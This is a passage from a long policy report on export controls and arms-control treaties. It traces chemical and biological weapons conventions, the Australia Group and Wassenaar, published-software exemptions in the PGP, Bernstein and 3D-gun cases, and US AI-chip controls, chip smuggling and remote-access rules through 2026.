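Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia first objected, then changed its position once members accepted Russia's proposal to list other types. Members adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, adding a total of five families. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2020) guidance on the new declarations.

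The Salisbury attack was illegal even before the listing, because the general-purpose criterion already applied. The listing added monitoring. The toxicologist Alastair Hay told Chemistry World that the OPCW tracks Schedule 1 chemicals down to milligram quantities. Listing whole families also makes it harder to evade the rule by slightly changing a molecule.

Adding Novichoks to the list nevertheless took 27 months from the attack and required Russia's agreement. Two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok. Declarations cannot constrain a state that is willing to lie in them. Kelle therefore wanted members to reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion as well as extend the list.

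### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The biological convention created no equivalent of the OPCW. Members exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member of the convention, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

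A special conference in 1994 set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol with stronger measures. Progress was slow. In the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) draft, square brackets marked disputed text, including the deadline for a state's first declaration and even the word "verification" in the protocol's name. By 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text that provided for declarations of the most relevant facilities, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

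The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its delegation argued that the protocol would not help detect cheating but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets to foreign visitors. The United States also feared the protocol would weaken export controls. European supporters thought imperfect checks were better than none, since a cheating state would at least have to maintain a false declaration and risk a visit. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

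The technical objection was partly right. A weapons programme can use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant, destroy its cultures quickly and grow new ones from a tiny sample, so inspectors cannot account for material as they do at nuclear sites. A clean visit therefore does not prove innocence, but the objection is weaker against requiring declarations, which investigators could compare with intelligence and former staff's accounts. The American decision ended the talks, though the text might have failed anyway, because the group worked by consensus and several developing countries wanted the text to limit export controls.

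### Where the current talks stand

Members returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) cautiously proposes another group, open to all members, to develop verification measures. That group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and possibly a permanent organisation, and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also expand the convention's support unit from four staff to seven.

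The working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the August 2026 session. The chairman opened the session by citing reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. By the end of the week, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text.

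That figure overstates the talks' progress, since no part binds anyone until members accept the whole. Delegates settled most of the topics that the proposed verification group would discuss, but they had still not agreed on how far it should operate by consensus, and the United States had questioned references to legally binding measures. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

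### The Australia Group and the complaint about trade

In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients and equipment through ordinary trade, often from Western companies. Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their controls, and the Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985. It now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. China and Russia are not members.

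The group's common lists began with chemical precursors and have included biological items since the early 1990s. They now cover:

- precursors, including many that are not on the convention's schedules
- equipment for chemical plants, such as corrosion-resistant reactors, valves and pumps
- dangerous pathogens and toxins
- biological equipment, such as large fermenters
- related technology and some software

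Members agree to require export licences for these items, and each decides its own cases. They tell one another about refusals, and a member is expected to consult the one that refused a sale before approving it. They also control unlisted goods when they have reason to suspect a weapons programme, which adds a purpose test to the lists. The arrangement is informal, so no treaty body can penalise a member for granting a licence carelessly.

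Many developing countries make the same complaint about this group as about the nuclear suppliers, but the equipment in dispute is for making medicines and vaccines. Their main legal argument is Article X of the biological convention, which commits members to the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each member interprets for itself what this duty requires. The chemical convention contains a similar promise about trade.

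Members of the group reply that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that Article III of the biological convention forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. In the passages that the BWC Working Group quotes, past review conferences told the convention's members not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, but also called for effective national export controls.

The reply justifies asking a buyer about the intended use. It does not help a hospital or vaccine company that is refused without explanation, because the group keeps its exchanges about refusals confidential and outsiders cannot check how many were reasonable. India long criticized such groups but joined this one in 2018, which suggests that some of the resentment was about exclusion.

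The same dispute held up the talks in August 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted a sentence on national trade rules to mention Article X. The United States objected that mentioning Article X without Article III would unbalance the text, and France, Germany and Japan also opposed the mention. India and Norway, which were mediating, had found a compromise on a neighbouring paragraph but not on this one.

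### A plot that neither treaties nor export controls stopped

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin at its own plant and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Its front companies had bought most of the chemicals inside Japan, so export controls did not apply to those purchases. The chemical convention was not yet in force, and Japan did not pass a law against making sarin until April.

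The convention now requires members to write its prohibitions into their criminal law, and Resolution 1540 places a similar duty on states outside the treaties. Police who learned of such a plot today could act on its purpose before anyone had made a weapon, whether or not the chemical was on a schedule. Declarations would not reveal the plot, because a cult would not file them. Export lists would help if the group needed foreign equipment, and precursor lists might prompt a supplier to report an unusual order.

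Knowledge is harder to control than equipment. Article I of the biological convention prohibits agents, weapons and means of delivery but does not mention information. The Australia Group controls technology, such as private instructions for producing a listed item, but exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. A member can therefore refuse to export a fermenter, but a published paper on how to use one needs no licence. Recent proposals to limit biological training data for AI models are meant to narrow this gap.

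## 1991 to 2020: published software is exempted from export controls

Like the Australia Group, the controls on conventional weapons and most other dual-use technology exempt public information. There the exemption covers software as well as scientific papers. Two long disputes in the United States were about whether it should cover software that works as a tool, one involving encryption programs and the other files for printing guns.

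### What the Wassenaar Arrangement controls

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. COCOM ended on 31 March 1994, according to a history by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that replaced it. The new group had 33 founding members by July 1996, including Russia and several of its former allies, and began applying its control lists that November.

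The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) commits members to control everything on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. As in the Australia Group, each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. A member that approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods must tell the others within 60 days if any of them refused the same sale in the past three years. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists.

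The lists cover "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The blueprint for a listed machine may therefore need a licence, as the machine does. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) controls such information even when it is also useful for an unlisted product. The document exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. It also exempts public-domain software and most software on general retail sale, though the retail exemption does not cover encryption.

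"Public domain" here means anything available without restrictions on passing it on, not just works that nobody owns, as in the usual sense. Privacy International's *Open-source software* points out that copyright makes no difference. Open-source programs, which are under copyright but free to copy, therefore qualify. The GNU Project, which develops free software, had feared that a revision of the lists would restrict free encryption programs. After reading the text, it called this a false alarm but noted that no lawyer had checked its interpretation.

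Members implement the lists through their own laws. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) exempts public-domain information and basic research even from EU controls on nuclear technology. The general notes to the EU list did not change in the latest revision, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

### Publication and "deemed exports" in American law

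The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, contain the American controls on dual-use items. Section 734.7 exempts published information. Under the August 2026 text (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through public libraries, open conferences or public websites counts. An author can also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

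The general test is whether the information has been published, regardless of how dangerous it is. A company may need a licence to send its confidential production methods abroad, but if it posts the same methods on a public website, they fall outside the regulations.

Fundamental research has its own exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national-security reasons. The exemption follows President Reagan's 1985 policy that the government should classify federally funded research that needs secrecy and leave the rest unrestricted. It applies only to export law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a scientist whose Department of Energy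 grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not break the export regulations, but the scientist could face penalties under other laws.

The regulations also define "export" broadly. According to a footnote in the federal appeals court opinion *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), the term covered conversations and visual inspections, even inside the United States if the other person was a foreign national. Lawyers call a disclosure to a foreign national inside the country a "deemed export". For example, a Californian company that needs a licence to send a controlled manufacturing method to India needs the same licence to show the method to an Indian engineer it employs in California on a temporary visa. The current rule covers technology and source code (the text that programmers write), but not object code (the machine-readable version), and it exempts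 permanent residents.

The rule closes a gap, since an engineer can learn a method and take that knowledge home. But it applies only while the information is private. If a university teaches the method in an open course, the same engineer can attend without anyone applying for a licence.

### The release of PGP

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. One of its officials told the court in Bernstein's case that the spread of such products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States.

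Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). In June 1991 it appeared on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The Independent reported that a friend of his had copied it to the internet. Zimmermann's lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann had given the program to friends as a political statement and had never intentionally exported it.

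Federal prosecutors in California began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. On 11 January 1996 they announced that they would not prosecute, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason and stressed that the law had not changed. Because the case never reached trial, no court decided whether posting a program online was an export, or whether Zimmermann was responsible for what his friend had done. By the time the investigation ended, PGP was available worldwide.

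### Bernstein and the argument that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, which converts an input of any length into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. A program can hash a secret key together with a value that changes at each step, then add the resulting unpredictable numbers to the message. A recipient with the same key can generate the same numbers and subtract them.

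The rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, which were publicly available. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption program. His source code was less than four pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein he would need a licence to export his scientific paper, his source code or a set of instructions in English. He sued. In June 1995 the department conceded that the paper needed no licence, but it still required one for the code and the instructions. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

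That December President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued similar restrictions. The exemption for published software did not apply to encryption. Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Source code was exempt in print but not on a floppy disk. In 1997 volunteers in Norway reassembled PGP by scanning books of its source code that had left the United States legally.

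The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. It treated the licensing scheme as a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but referred applications had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

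The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that people write source code to be read by other people, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it. It added that even if the code has a direct function, the ideas it expresses are still protected.

Judge Nelson, dissenting, agreed that academics sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but he thought most people wanted encryption code for what it does, as they would a piece of equipment. He thought the rules regulated conduct in general, so Bernstein could challenge how they applied to him but could not have them struck down for everyone.

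The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software was expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a court might have been upheld, because the ruling rested partly on the lack of these safeguards.

### The rules of 2000

On 30 September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing and withdrew the opinion, which then no longer had legal force (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

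From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online without a licence or prior review. The publisher only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. Later amendments extended the exemption to object code compiled from such source code. Since 2021, publishers have had to send a notice only for software with non-standard cryptography.

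The Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back to the district court in April 2000. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, he amended his complaint because he considered the new rules still too burdensome. The case ended in 2003 without a ruling that restored the 1999 opinion, so that opinion's holding that source code is protected speech is not binding precedent. Readers could miss this in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a summary by EFF, the digital-rights group that supported him.

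A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did set a precedent in April 2000, when it held that the First Amendment protects source code in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It also said that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, so it did not settle whether the old ones were lawful.

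Lawsuits were probably only part of the reason the government retreated. American companies had been pressing for permission to compete with foreign sellers of encryption, and The Independent noted in 1996 that a strong, free, and already widely circulated program would make their request hard to refuse.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take them down while it considered whether they needed an export licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

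Defense Distributed sued in 2015, also on free-speech grounds. The following year the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the controls while the case continued. It reasoned that files posted during the case would stay online essentially forever even if the company lost, while the company could still publish them later if it won. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to allow publication of the gun files. Washington State and other states sued, and a federal judge blocked the change. Meanwhile the government was moving many civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's control list, where the exemption for published information would have freed any gun file posted online from export controls. In January 2020 the Commerce Department therefore added an exception to the exemption. Files posted online remain controlled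 if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the working mechanism).

An injunction in March 2020 kept the files under the State Department's stricter rules. An appeals court overturned it the following year, ruling that Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that the files had moved to the bureau's jurisdiction.

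The exception is still in force, so posting a ready-to-print gun file online for anyone to download generally requires a licence, while publishing a printed book of drawings for the same gun does not. The exception resembles Judge Nelson's view of encryption code because it depends on what a file can do when loaded into a machine. The exception could not remove copies already in circulation.

### Which arguments reached a court

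Courts examined the free speech argument most thoroughly. Judges in the Sixth and Ninth Circuits accepted that source code can express ideas, but neither court held that the government may never control it. Their cases concerned text that programmers read and discuss, so it is less clear how their reasoning would apply to object code or to billions of numerical weights, which hardly anyone reads.

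The speech claim included an argument from science. Cryptographers publish source code so that colleagues can run it and look for weaknesses, and the Ninth Circuit found evidence that some in the field were censoring themselves for fear of the licensing authorities. The judges also said that encryption protects ordinary people's privacy, but they did not base their decision on this.

The main argument against the exemption is that publishing a program does not make it less dangerous. A program that hides a terrorist's messages works equally well whether it came from a public website or a private sale, and publication gives it to more people. American law allows for this argument only where publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not claim that Bernstein's code met this standard, so the court never had to weigh the danger.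 In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

That outcome supports the remaining argument for the exemption, that recalling public information is futile, though no court in the encryption cases ruled on that argument. The Fifth Circuit used the same fact, that nobody can retrieve a file once it has spread, as a reason to keep the controls in place until the case was over. The two positions are compatible, because a government can leave already public files alone and still examine a dangerous file before release. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* applies both to open AI models, which a US rule of January 2025 on model weights left uncontrolled. It argues that export controls would not fully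 contain them, and proposes that developers assess each model before release and limit the riskiest ones to vetted researchers.

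## 2022 to 2026: advanced chips become the controlled input

Chips have to be physically shipped, unlike published programs, which anyone can copy. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. The rules have changed almost every year since, usually because companies found a lawful way around them or because the White House changed its mind.

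### The rule of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Earlier controls on Americans' work abroad generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme, but the bureau argued that sellers often cannot tell because China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly. It therefore controlled the hardware for every buyer in China and presumed that it would refuse most licence applications. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, whether a substance is legal depends on the holder's purpose.

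Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The rule covered these chips through a "foreign direct product" provision, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment.

The United States acted alone. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) notes that it was unusual to target one country and to restrict essentially commercial goods so early in the supply chain. The Wassenaar group was very unlikely to agree to such a rule, since Russia is a member and can block changes. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had recently said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in logic and memory chips.

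### How the A800 met the first limit

The 2022 test covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for speed, measured as the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds: it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, with the same processor but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar change to the faster H100 to produce the H800.

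Slower links between chips delay training, because thousands of chips constantly share results and sit idle while they wait for them. But engineers can arrange the work to reduce this traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The bureau later defended putting the 2022 rule into effect immediately, arguing in part that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. The A800 and H800 fell below the rule's interconnect limit, so those buyers could still buy them legally for about a year.

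### Two numbers replace the interconnect limit

The rewritten rule of October 2023 dropped the interconnect test. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau says it also wanted to make the calculations simpler, after a commenter complained that only a small group of experts could follow the original. The new test uses two numbers:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

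performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Manufacturers usually count a multiply-accumulate (a multiplication and an addition) as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. For the H100, that is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the product is the same. Some data sheets list double these speeds for models with many zeros among their weights, but the test excludes that increase.

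Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out four ways for a chip to fall under the control:

- Clause a.1 covers a TPP of 4,800 or more.
- Clause a.2 covers a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- Clause b.1 covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92.
- Clause b.2 covers a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

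The "a" clauses cover the strongest chips. The "b" clauses create what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a grey zone, where sellers must notify the government before shipping and may face restrictions later. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule also exempts some powerful gaming chips that their makers do not sell for data centres.

Applied to Nvidia's published speeds, and assuming that the H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, the test gives these results:

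| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | a.1 and a.2 |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | a.1 and a.2 |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | a.2 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | none |

The density test is meant to cover small data-centre chips such as the L4. Without it, a company could divide an H100 design into eight chips, each with a TPP of 1,979, and sell them all. With the test, clause a.2 would apply to these chips, because each would also have an eighth of the area and the density would stay at 19.4. Dividing the design into ten would avoid the clause, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just below the floor. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would cost more, use more power and slow the work.

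The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the rewrite, narrowly avoided the controls. Its score is 32 points below the 2,400 at which clause b.1 begins, so a chip 1.4% faster would have been covered. Its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 in clause b.2. To stay below these thresholds, Nvidia made the H20 about 85% slower at arithmetic than the H100.

The 2023 rule also required a licence for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the firm took delivery, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule extended licence requirements to some forty countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where officials expected to approve most applications.

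### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The United States and 18 close allies would have been able to buy them with few restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes would still have faced refusal. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had a national cap, typically 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders would not have counted toward the cap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the limit for these orders as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

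The tiers had a reasonable purpose, since chips that can't lawfully go to China can still reach it through a neighbouring country. But the caps also restricted friendly countries with no record of diversion and gave them a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Nothing replaced it for eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies were unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied. A March 2026 draft would have brought back licences for nearly the whole world, but it never took effect. In November 2026 the bureau formally repealed the tiers and the same rule's control on the weights of closed models.

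### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. It cited the speed of the chip's memory and interconnect, which the 2023 test leaves out. When a model writes text, the chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than the standard H100. A chip that is poor at training can therefore be good at inference, which uses most AI compute.

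The administration let H20 sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from them. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it.

President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is 6.7 times the H20's. It still falls under clause a.1, but since January 2026 officials have considered applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions: sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's shipments to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the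 country.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, justified the change by saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also seem to have concluded that selling an older chip might slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia, as long as they withheld the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake that would help the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

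By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The companies had received none, because Beijing had advised against the purchases. Chinese officials had earlier said they would approve H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, and had considered requiring buyers to take a share of Chinese chips as well. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Beijing also fears somebody could tamper with the chips in the United States, which they must pass through under the American tariff.

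By November 2026, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, a fraction of an H200's price, so Nvidia must have accounted for most of the stock at another time or not at all.

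On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The shipments stopped even though American policy still allows them to be approved case by case.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

Refusing to sell chips would achieve little in the long run if China could make equally good ones. The 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence to help develop or produce advanced chips in China, even with foreign equipment. Under a definition that Holland & Knight (2024) summarise, "advanced" includes processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and storage chips with at least 128 layers.

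The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which draw the finest patterns, to China. Chinese factories had already bought many older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can draw fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. Even so, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023.

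American rules alone could not cut off this supply, because much of the equipment is made in the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own licence requirements in 2023, and Washington extended its list that October, apparently to match theirs. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau added eight entries to its control list and revised eight more in December 2024. The bureau also claimed authority over more equipment made abroad. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* states the aim of delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry more bluntly than the 2022 rule did.

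The same package covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. A Chinese factory that can produce a good processor still needs this memory to make a competitive AI chip.

Chinese designers could also have their chips made abroad. In a 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. Since January 2025 manufacturers have had to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption. The change also affects other countries. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026),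 Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel that the bureau has not already approved.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from reported deals, market listings and people in the trade, because nobody keeps records of illegal shipments. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling at the low end would weaken the controls only slightly, but the high end would be enough chips to supply several of that year's largest training clusters. In July the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

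Court cases confirm that the trade is large but don't establish its total size. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, alleging that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers and sent many of them on to China. The trade relies on ordinary methods such as intermediary companies, false paperwork and re-export from a third country. The Khan network used similar methods for centrifuge parts.

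One proposed remedy is to verify the location of exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of this check. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a request that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, and it does not identify who is using the chip. Chinese regulators cited American calls for such tracking when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip.

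For now the government relies mainly on licences and paperwork. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. As direct sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained a model on rented servers there. The Financial Times reported that November that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

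Most lawyers thought this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the bureau had long advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests that officials doubted they already had it. The bill had not become law by November 2026, when the bureau restricted remote access anyway.

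The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in all to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A data centre that later takes on such customers needs its own licence, even if it bought the chips lawfully. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue serving them. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos, is exempt.

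Sellers are expected to find out whom their customers serve. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to provide this information is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. This brings back a purpose test, though it relies on private companies instead of inspectors.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would need about nine months to train the example model of 100 billion parameters, by which time better models would probably have appeared. Fine-tuning a published model of the same size, at 1% of the training compute, would take under three days. The threshold therefore seriously hinders training frontier models from scratch but barely affects adapting existing ones.

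A company that rents a little computing power from each of several unconnected providers may also stay below the line at every one, because the rule adds up computing power only across "linked" data centres that work as one system. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States either, because chips installed there have not left the country.

The legal basis may not last. The bureau claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited this business when a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's statements about past arrangements contestable, and data centres that relied on the earlier advice have reason to contest them. The bureau could also revise the text after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

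The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That gives some idea of how much renting was going on. Nvidia said it expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If so, the rules will move computing power from Chinese companies to their competitors at little cost to Nvidia. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures without naming any.

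### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

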